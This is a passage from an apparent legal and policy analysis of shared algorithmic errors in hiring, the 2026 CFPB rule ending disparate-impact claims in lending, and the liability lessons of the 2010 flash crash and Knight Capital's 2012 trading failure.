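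The three-candidate example assumes the candidates are equally good at the job. If they aren't, it matters who misses out. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a market in which firms see only a rough estimate of each applicant's ability. A strong applicant with an unluckily low score gets no offers if all firms share one estimate, but if each firm makes its own estimate, she needs only one firm to recognise her ability. With many firms making separate estimates, and errors that are rarely extreme, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants.

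When firms share one estimate of each applicant, the people it favours get offers from every firm and can take their first choice, whereas under separate estimates many people settle for whichever firm happened to like them. Applicants as a group therefore end up in jobs they like better under the shared estimate. But a strong applicant who would almost certainly have found some job under separate estimates runs a real risk of finding none under the shared one, and a weaker applicant may get the job instead.

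Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate assessments contain more information, but point out that a single model could combine them. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared model that averaged every firm's separate estimate chose better people than the firms did separately. They are unsure whether anyone would build it, since someone would have to pay for all the separate assessments first.

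### Why employers might share a model anyway

Raghavan had earlier helped start the formal study of the problem with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). In the paper, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each can use its own recruiters or a more accurate model available to both. Under fairly mild conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does better with the model whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

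Suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to an employer. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the model does so 59% of the time. A standard mathematical model of imperfect rankings then gives the average value of a firm's hire as follows.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | $62,100 | $61,500 |
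| Firm uses the shared model | $63,600 | $61,700 |

In either column, the firm gains by switching to the model. But if both firms switch, each gets $61,700 instead of $62,100. When they share a ranking, the second firm to hire has to take the person ranked second, whereas its own recruiters would give it a fresh opinion on who is the best of those left.

The loss in this example is less than 1%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved a limit on how large it can get. When each firm chooses what is best for itself, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best combination of choices. The proof assumes, roughly, that every source of advice is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If some of the advice is systematically biased, the guarantee weakens as the bias grows, and there is no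 guarantee if the bias can be arbitrarily severe.

Employers therefore have some reason to avoid a bad shared model, since they could hire good people their rivals overlook. This protects the golfer somewhat, but only if an employer can discover that golfers are good workers, and an employer that never interviews a golfer won't discover this. Hedden and Raghavan regard this failure to explore as perhaps the strongest objection to shared models.

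### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a chance at a job. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel thinks an applicant has had a chance only if a person considers her application. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They add that getting past the first screen is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

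The pymetrics study counts recommendations, which aren't fixed in number because anyone who scores above 0.5 gets one. Its results are compatible with Hedden and Raghavan's argument, because a shared vendor could leave more people without any recommendation while the number of people without jobs stayed the same.

How the time out of work is spread between people would then matter. Suppose one shared model keeps Bea out of work for two years and Ana for none, while separate models would have kept each out for one. Average unemployment is the same in both cases. But if long unemployment uses up savings, harms health and deters later employers, two years out of work can do more than twice as much harm as one, so the shared model does more harm overall.

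Researchers could test this if they could follow applicants from screening through interviews to hiring, and track how long they were unemployed. They would compare similar people in markets where most employers use a single vendor and markets where employers use several. Hedden and Raghavan's case would be much stronger if long periods of unemployment were no more common in the single-vendor markets, and Creel's would be much stronger if they were clearly more common there.

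Even that comparison wouldn't show whether the models were wrong about the people they rejected. To find out, employers would have to interview, and sometimes hire, a few rejected applicants chosen at random, much as a bank would have to lend to some applicants its model had turned down. Interviewing is less risky than lending, since the employer stands to lose a few hours rather than the amount of a loan. Random selection would also give the golfer another chance to be considered.

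Until someone collects such data, the case for a special legal standard rests on a plausible harm of unknown size. There is good evidence that rejections coincide, at least for one vendor, but the evidence that wrongful rejections coincide comes mostly from tests of language models, not from real hiring.

### Mobley v. Workday

One lawsuit may produce some of the missing evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that the discrimination statutes did not cover a software supplier.

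In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over to Workday's tools the job of rejecting applicants, which their own staff used to do. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact.

The agency ruling matters for shared errors because it can make the vendor liable. The vendor can correct the model for every customer, which an employer that rents the model can't do.

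In May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over, which allowed others to join the age-discrimination claim. More than 15,000 have opted in. Workday filed further papers in November 2026, and the court has set a hearing for March 2027.

At the preliminary stage, the applicants needed only a plausible case that they shared an important question of law or fact. The judge found that they shared the question of whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and sought different jobs from employers who used its tools in different ways. In such cases, a defendant can raise these differences again once both sides have gathered evidence, and the court can then break up the group. Whether thousands of people can sue together therefore depends partly on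 whether the tools worked similarly across employers.

Pymetrics trained most of its models for particular clients, yet its records show that the models still rejected the same people more often than chance predicts. A vendor therefore can't show that its decisions were independent just by pointing out that each client had its own settings. But the racial disparities varied a lot from job to job, and by the researchers' test, 690 of the 772 positions had no disparate impact on Black applicants, so applicants screened by the same vendor did not necessarily suffer the same harm.

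If the court breaks up the group, its 15,000 members would have to pursue their claims separately. Few could afford the experts needed to analyse the software, and none would have much evidence from a single rejection.

### Why testing each position misses systemic rejection

Testing each position separately reveals disparities that pooling hides, but it can't identify people whom every employer rejects. Suppose the same 50 women and 50 men apply to five employers, and each employer rejects ten women and ten men.

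| Whom the employers reject | Four-fifths ratio at each employer | Women rejected by all five | Men rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people each time | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same people each time | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| The same women but different men | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |

In all three cases, every employer selects men and women at the same rate and so passes the four-fifths rule. In the third case, however, all five employers reject the same fifth of the women, while each man is rejected by only one employer.

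Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, show that something like the last row can arise in college admissions. If colleges' assessments of one group are more closely correlated than their assessments of another, members of the first group are more likely to end up with no place, even if each college ranks the two groups equally. This could happen in hiring if employers knew men through varied personal contacts but judged women mainly by the same test score. Employers would then tend to underrate the same women, those whose scores understated their ability, while a man underrated by one employer would get a separate assessment from the next.

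Disparate-impact law is hard to apply to the last row because a case normally starts from one employer's practice, and each employer here can show equal rates. A woman might do better by suing the vendor as the employers' agent and asking the court to consider the vendor's recommendations to all five. *Mobley* makes that argument easier to bring but has not established that a court should count rejections across employers.

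The 20 people in the middle row have less hope of a legal remedy. If they have nothing in common except golf, no discrimination statute protects them, however many employers turn them away. Negligence law is unlikely to help them either, since each employer may have had good reason to buy the model and none had a duty to find out what the others were doing.

Government statistics won't reveal these people either. Large US employers report the demographics of their staff each year, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the reports are aggregated and anonymous, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from employer to employer. Vendors can often track applicants this way. Pymetrics gave each applicant a single identifier, which made the study possible, and the researchers suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such records.

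A legislature could go further and make vendors report how many people with, say, five or more applications had received no recommendation. Even an accurate model would leave some people in that group, because some apply only for jobs they can't do. If the number were high, that would be a reason to interview some of them and find out whether the model was wrong about them. The count would miss anyone whom several vendors had each rejected once or twice, unless a regulator matched applicants' records across vendors, which would somewhat reduce their privacy.

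## Lending: whether a ban on intended discrimination can reach a model

Someone denied a job because of a biased test can sue under the Civil Rights Act without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Federal credit regulations allowed a similar claim for nearly fifty years, until the CFPB removed it in 2026. Under the new regulations, a refused borrower has to show that the lender intended to discriminate, but a credit model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

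### The college's default rate

Earnest Operations, an American student-loan company, used models to decide who got a loan and on what terms. One input was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans.

Suppose two nurses with the same salary, savings and debts apply for a loan. The cohort default rate, the share of a college's borrowers who defaulted, is 4% for the first nurse's college and 12% for the second's. A model that uses this rate may charge the second nurse more, or refuse her, because other borrowers from her college defaulted. The rate can still improve the model's predictions on average, since it reflects things the lender doesn't measure, such as how much help graduates can get from their families.

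Now suppose 40% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants went to colleges with high default rates. Any penalty for attending those colleges falls on Black applicants more than two and a half times as often as on white applicants. The college's default rate works as a proxy for race, although race is not an input and perhaps nobody at the lender thought about it.

In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that something similar had happened at Earnest, where the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants for one product more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. The office also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its staff, and had automatically refused some applicants because of their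 immigration status.

Earnest denied the allegations, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. It must stop using the cohort default rate and the immigration rule, and must report regularly to the attorney general. Paul Hastings' *Disparate Impact Lives* adds that Earnest may not use a college's rank and must set up a team to test all its AI lending models for discrimination. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Earnest had a good enough business reason to use the variable.

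### The CFPB's new rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned lending discrimination based on sex or marital status. Congress added race, age and other traits in 1976. In 1977 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulations under the act, provided for an "effects test", as disparate impact is called in credit law. The test followed the rule in employment law, including the defence of a legitimate business need.

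The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, replaced the effects test with a statement that the act does not provide for one. The change took effect on July 21.

The bureau relies mainly on the wording of the credit act, which only forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected trait. Employment law, by contrast, forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and housing law forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court pointed to these phrases about consequences when it allowed disparate-impact claims under both laws.

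The bureau also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact suits will consider race to even out their approval rates. The act forbids this, and the Constitution may too. The bureau says this liability could also burden developers of AI models that would expand access to credit.

The bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The bureau answered that the act's wording matters most and that the report can't make up for the missing phrase about consequences. Critics also noted that courts setting punitive damages must consider under the act how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The bureau thought this could refer to degrees of intent, such as deliberate versus reckless violations.

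The most awkward precedent for the bureau is a 2015 Supreme Court decision on the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. That part forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and has no phrase about consequences, yet the Court held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The bureau replies that a neighbouring clause, which exempts property appraisers, would be pointless unless Congress expected such claims, and that the credit act has no similar clause. Its argument therefore depends heavily on an exemption that Congress added years after the original act.

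Critics argued that disparate impact matters most for AI models, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The bureau answered that if the act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims, Congress chose that result. The bureau may be right about the law, but its answer doesn't address how many harmful models a ban on intended discrimination would miss.

### Two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies sued the bureau in Washington on May 27, 2026. They argue that it misread the act, exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director.

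They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued, as Consumer Finance Monitor points out, so lenders now operate under it. Both sides have agreed to seek judgment without a trial. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, so a decision is unlikely before then. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well side with the bureau.

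The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in Boston on October 29. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, quotes one of their lawyers saying credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products".

A win for the challengers may not help everyone refused a loan before the ruling, because the act protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A lender could argue that it relied on the 2026 rule when it stopped looking for disparities.

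### Housing law and state law

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its regulation on these claims. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concludes that the claims would survive but become harder to bring, because courts would have to work out the details. The Fair Housing Act does not cover student loans, car loans or credit cards. Unlike the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it also does not protect people from discrimination based on age, marital status or income from public assistance.

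Some states have their own rules. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, maintains that disparate-impact law remains enforceable and that federal agencies can't rewrite state statutes. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed regulation that covers home lending and automated decisions.

In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's regulation, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the regulation lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is statistically meaningful. It argues that the safest way to comply is to consider race, which federal law forbids. The court had not ruled when Romero wrote.

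If the nurse with the 12% college lives in Massachusetts, the state attorney general may act for her, as that office did against Earnest. In a state without a law like Massachusetts's, she could still sue the lender herself under the credit act, but she would have to convince a court that the act allows disparate-impact claims despite the new rule. She could expect little help from federal agencies, which have stopped bringing such cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the FTC was among the latest to stop, in August 2026.

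### What a ban on intended discrimination can still catch

A lender breaks even an intent-only rule if it gives its model the applicant's sex as an input. Even if the lender has nothing against women and added the input only to predict repayment better, it has deliberately treated applicants differently because of their sex. An investigator can usually prove this from the list of inputs. The credit act makes an exception for age, which lenders may use in a statistically sound scoring system.

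The new regulation also covers neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. Suppose a bank manager adds the cohort default rate to a model because he wants fewer Black borrowers, and an engineer at another bank adds it because it improves the predictions. Both banks reject the same applicants, but only the manager's bank has broken the rule.

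Emails might reveal the manager's intent, and so might a test of the model. If removing the variable leaves the predictions just as good and closes much of the racial gap, the bank will struggle to explain why it was there. But if the variable improves the predictions, the manager can use that as an excuse for including it. A model can also build a proxy that nobody chose, for example by combining shopping habits that together reveal an applicant's sex.

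The outcome is less clear when a lender finds a disparity and leaves it in place. Suppose the second bank tests its model, learns that the college variable lowers approvals for Black applicants, and keeps the variable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans although Massachusetts knew that it would mostly benefit men. The Court held that discriminatory intent requires officials to have acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. If a court applied the same test to the bank, the bank's knowledge could be evidence of intent but would not be enough to prove it.

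An intent-only rule gives lenders a reason not to test their models, because a lender that never tests can't be accused of ignoring the results. Some lenders asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### Testing a model

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A loan officer may hide her reasons for refusing someone, or may not know them, but an investigator can rerun a model with one detail about the applicant changed and see whether the decision changes.

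They distinguish the algorithm that scores applicants from the training process that produces it. People make several choices in that process, including which outcome the model should predict, which inputs it may use and how to train it. Each choice leaves a record that an investigator can examine if the law requires companies to keep their data and models.

If a lender trains a model to predict which applicants its staff would have approved, the model will reproduce their prejudices. If it trains the model to predict who repays, those prejudices matter less, though they still affect whose repayments the lender could observe. The Massachusetts allegation that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary human decisions concerns this choice of what to predict.

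An investigator can test how much particular design choices in a lending model contribute to a racial gap in approvals, which she could not do with a loan officer's judgment. Suppose a lender's model approves white applicants 26 percentage points more often than Black applicants. She retrains it to predict repayment instead of past approvals, and the gap falls to 20 points. She then removes the cohort default rate from its inputs, and the gap falls to 12.5. She can attribute six points of the gap to what the model was trained to predict and 7.5 to the cohort default rate, although the split may depend on the order in which she makes the changes.

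This is a good reason to ask more of a lender that uses a model than of one that relies on officers. But under an intent-only rule, the investigator could prove that 7.5 points of the gap were avoidable and still lose the case, because nobody intended the gap.

### Searching for a fairer model

The old effects test, like the employment law it was based on, let a borrower win by showing that the lender could reasonably have met its business need in a less discriminatory way. With models, a lender can search for such alternatives systematically, because many models often predict repayment about equally well.

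The lender first decides how much accuracy it can give up. It trains many models with different inputs, settings and random starting points, and tests them on past applications held out of training. It discards the models that predict too poorly, compares the remaining models' approval rates by group, and chooses the model with the smallest gap. Finally, it checks that model on a fresh set of applications.

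Suppose 8,000 white people and 2,000 Black people apply for loans, and the lender can make 6,000. It compares four models.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap in percentage points | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the cohort default rate | 5,120 (64%) | 880 (44%) | 20 | 240 (4.0%) |
| B, without it | 5,000 (62.5%) | 1,000 (50%) | 12.5 | 243 (4.05%) |
| C, with other inputs changed too | 4,920 (61.5%) | 1,080 (54%) | 7.5 | 252 (4.2%) |
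| D, the smallest gap | 4,840 (60.5%) | 1,160 (58%) | 2.5 | 300 (5.0%) |

Model B closes more than a third of the gap, and its three extra defaults could easily be due to chance. If each default costs $10,000, B costs the lender an extra $5 per loan, C $20 and D $100. Under the old effects test, a lender would have little excuse for refusing to switch from A to B, but a strong defence for refusing to switch to D.

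An industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers and drop rules that exclude them needlessly. The example suggests that this incentive may not be enough. Model A earns slightly more than Model B, so a lender that cares only about profit has no reason to switch to B, and a lender that trains only one model will never find B.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more exact method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The method solves directly for the model with the smallest disparity that stays within fixed limits on errors, instead of training models and checking whether one happens to be fairer. It either finds a fairer alternative or proves that no linear model can do better on the data.

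They measured disparity by comparing how often a model would refuse loans to people in each group who would have repaid. Applying the method to real consumer-finance data, they found that common training methods can produce disparities that a lender could have avoided without making the model's predictions worse. That supports the idea behind model B, but it doesn't show how often lenders' own models have this problem.

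### Objections to the search

The search can lead to a less accurate model, which can harm borrowers as well as the lender. Under model D, 60 more borrowers default, which damages their credit and may leave them worse off than if they had been refused. Somebody has to judge whether lending to 200 more Black applicants justifies C's 12 extra defaults, because the answer can't be calculated. Under the old effects test, courts decided what a lender could "reasonably" achieve.

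Comparing approval gaps also requires data on race. Mortgage lenders collect it. The regulations generally forbid other lenders to ask applicants their race, so those lenders estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. These estimates are often wrong about individuals, which makes the gaps harder to measure.

A more serious objection is that a lender who uses race to choose between models may be discriminating. If the lender can make only 6,000 loans, switching from A to B gives loans to 120 more Black applicants and 120 fewer white applicants. Critics of the bureau's rule answered that the number of loans isn't fixed, since a lender can often approve more people. That is true of many lenders, but not of one that has no more money to lend.

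The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates scored well enough. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, unless the city had strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case.

A lender that compares models before using any of them is in a better position than New Haven, because it takes no result away from anyone. Model B also scores every applicant by the same rules, without using race. But under *Ricci*, the city's possible defence rested partly on the threat of a disparate-impact suit, and the 2026 rule weakens that threat for most loans other than mortgages. The rule may make a voluntary search riskier as well as less necessary.

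Lenders also complain that the search for a less discriminatory model has no natural end. The Mortgage Bankers Association says New Jersey's regulation makes home lenders prove that no alternative would have been less discriminatory. A lender that has trained 1,000 models can't rule out that the next one would be fairer. The method of Gillis and her co-authors can show that no fairer model exists, but only for one type of model, one set of inputs and one set of data.

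Searching longer can also produce false successes. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true gap of 12 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best-looking model will then appear to have a gap of about nine points, so the lender needs to check it on fresh applications. A workable law would have to specify how much searching is enough, for instance by requiring a documented search each time the lender retrains its model. After that search, it would put the burden on a challenger to produce a better model.

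### Reasons for a refusal

The credit act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. The lender's duty to give those reasons does not depend on intent, and the 2026 rule does not change it. A lender can't meet this duty by writing that the applicant's score was too low, because that doesn't tell her what lowered the score.

Suppose the nurse scores 560 and needs 600. To find the reasons for her low score, the lender can replace her inputs with typical values one at a time. Typical card balances would add 30 points, a typical college default rate would add 25, and a typical length of credit history would add 15. A good notice would list the three reasons in that order. If the lender compared her with approved applicants instead of typical ones, the college default rate might come first. In more complex models, two inputs can also matter together when neither matters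 much alone.

Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's notices were inaccurate and kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. If Earnest had told applicants that their college's default rate counted against them, some might have complained, and a lawyer might have guessed which groups the variable would hurt most. But an applicant can't see the disparity from a notice, because it covers only her own refusal. A regulator could learn more by collecting thousands of notices and checking which reasons appear most often for which groups.

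Notices are most useful when the applicant can do something about the reason, such as credit card debt she can pay off, rather than something she can't change, such as where she went to college.

### Shared scores and shared mistakes

In hiring, employers reject the same applicants when they buy tools from the same vendor or from vendors whose models make similar mistakes. Lenders also draw on the same few credit bureaus, which record people's debts and payments. If a bureau wrongly lists an unpaid $4,000 debt in the nurse's name, ten lenders may refuse her even if their models have nothing else in common.

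She has a remedy that a rejected job applicant usually lacks. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can see her file and dispute the debt, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. If the bureau deletes the debt, it corrects the mistake for every lender that uses its files. This makes a shared error easier to correct than ten separate ones, as long as it is a factual error that she can recognise.

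A borrower can't dispute a credit file that is accurate but contains too little. *How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information. Searching for a fairer model won't help much, because a lender needs other evidence about these borrowers, such as rent payments.

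Shared mistakes can also lead lenders to approve too many loans. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness shared by widely used AI models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks, and so misprice credit or lend to the wrong people. The committee compared this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 financial crisis.

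Suppose ten banks each make 10,000 loans and expect 3% of them to default, or 3,000 in all. A fifth of each bank's loans go to people with irregular incomes, whose true default rate is 10%. If one bank's model misses this, total defaults rise to 3,140. If all ten banks use models that make the same mistake, defaults rise to 4,400, and every bank takes the loss at the same time. Discrimination law doesn't cover this mistake unless it also falls on a protected group, so bank regulators have to look for it separately.

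### Measuring the gap

An intent-only law misses disparities that nobody wanted and that lenders could have avoided at little cost. A regulator could find out how common these are by obtaining the models and data of a random sample of lenders and searching for alternatives. The 2026 rule would have done borrowers little harm if the regulator rarely found a model that narrowed the approval gap by more than a point or two at the same accuracy, but it would have allowed many avoidable disparities if the regulator often found models like B.

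Even then, lenders might adopt fairer models without being sued. Researchers could compare approvals after July 2026 in states that still allow disparate-impact claims with approvals in states that don't. They would have to account for lenders that use one model nationwide, since a model built to comply with Massachusetts law would also protect applicants in other states. One commenter told the CFPB that, for this reason, banks would probably keep their compliance programmes much as they are.

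Mortgages would be the easiest loans to study because lenders report applicants' race to the government, but mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims. The 2026 rule matters most for student loans, car loans and credit cards. To study those, researchers would have to estimate each applicant's race or persuade lenders to share what they know.

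## Trading: whether liability after the event can govern fast markets

A trading firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone finds the flaw in its program, whereas a lender that finds a flaw in its model after a month can still reopen that month's refusals. Programs now do most of the trading on US stock exchanges, often in millionths of a second, but the law still controls them largely by punishing someone after something goes wrong. Two well-documented failures, one across a whole market and one inside a single firm, show roughly how long people have to step in.

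### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The collapse began in E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself, because it makes money on the contracts if the index falls.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The following sequence, in New York time, combines that account with details from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

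| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them as the price drops |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to under 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to recover |
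| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it started |

A sale of that size usually took about five hours, according to a New York Times article that Posner summarises in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. This one took 20 minutes because the program's sales target was 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

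Tying sales to trading volume keeps the fund a small part of the market, but it also makes the program sell faster as trading becomes more frantic, even if nobody new wants to buy. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders buy those and quickly sell them to each other, total volume might rise to 40,000, and the program would then sell 3,600.

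Kirilenko and colleagues studied E-mini trades account by account over four days. The traders who buy and sell within the day, including the high-frequency firms, together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. The high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the days before. Yadav cites the regulators' finding that many of them left the market as prices became erratic. They broke no duty by leaving, because the E-mini market doesn't oblige anyone to keep buying.

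People had about 13 minutes to step in before the pause. The fund's staff could have stopped the program, or set a minimum price before starting it. Other traders could see the price falling, but not who was selling or how much was left to sell.

Then the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades until an auction sets a new price. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but it gives programs, and traders who are already watching, a chance to place new orders.

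CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing back buyers and starting the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, and the buyers might have come back anyway. But individual stocks had no pause that applied on every exchange, and some kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. The SEC recorded that Procter & Gamble fell by about 37% and one stock worth over $40 traded at a penny.

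No standard of liability fits the fund's sale easily. The fund sold to protect its investments, which is a lawful purpose, and other traders traded as they did every day. In April 2015, almost five years later, the Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in Britain. It alleged that his false orders made up about 29% of all E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. But commentators doubt that he could have caused the crash alone, and the regulators' original report had pointed to the fund. Complete trading records showed who sold what, but they did not establish whose sales contributed most to the crash.

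### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012 had a single, known cause, so it is a cleaner test of what liability can do. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using order-routing software called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new software. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

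At 8:01 on the morning of the failure, one of Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them, so the firm missed its best chance to prevent the loss.

When the market opened, the eighth server kept trading on orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and its data lagged when trading was heavy. The router kept sending orders while technicians looked for the fault. In trying to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which triggered the old fault on those servers too.

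By the end, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. The table shows estimates of how much Knight would have saved by stopping earlier, assuming that its positions grew at a steady pace and its losses grew in proportion.

| Trading stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
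| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

No person could have enforced the $2 million limit, because at this pace the router passed it in under a second. But someone with the authority to disconnect the router could have taken five minutes to decide and still prevented almost 90% of the loss. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect it.

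In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, equal to 2.6% of what it had already lost. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant harm, because the rule Knight broke required "reasonably designed" controls, which is close to a negligence standard.

Knight had a strong financial reason to check the eighth server but didn't, because nobody had thought about the danger. It had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market. Under liability, a small loss is supposed to lead a firm to prevent a large one, but Knight corrected only the system involved and didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

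The failure also affected people who had nothing to do with Knight. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some people who traded those shares that morning got worse prices than they should have, and others got better ones.

### Yadav's case against all three standards

Yadav argues that intent, negligence and strict liability each fail in automated markets. She accepts that automation makes familiar kinds of fraud easier to prove, because every order leaves a record and investigators can read the program. The intent standard works less well for newer tactics. A program may send and cancel thousands of orders to find the best price, slowing everyone else down. The disruption is deliberate, but the aim is lawful and many firms do the same, so regulators mostly pursue the obvious cases. Even those cases are slow, and the SEC did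 not settle its first manipulation case against an algorithmic trading firm until October 2014, over trades made in 2009.

Under a negligence standard, a court would have to decide how many errors a careful firm may make. Yadav thinks some errors are unavoidable, because programmers have to guess in advance how the market will behave. She cites a count of 18,520 sudden spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011, each lasting about a second and a half. If the standard is lenient, firms can trade on unchecked information and leave others with the losses. If it is strict, firms may take bigger risks to recover what they spend on precautions, and regulators will have more offenders than they can pursue.

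Courts would also struggle to divide the blame. When one firm's error moves prices, other firms' programs can keep trading, which spreads the error, or withdraw, which leaves fewer buyers. It is hard to say which a reasonable trader would choose.

Strict liability avoids such questions, but Yadav, like Bathaee, doubts it can work when a firm can't predict the harm. A toy factory that expects 5% of its toys to be faulty can set money aside for claims, but a trading firm can't do this for a rare error that spreads across several exchanges.

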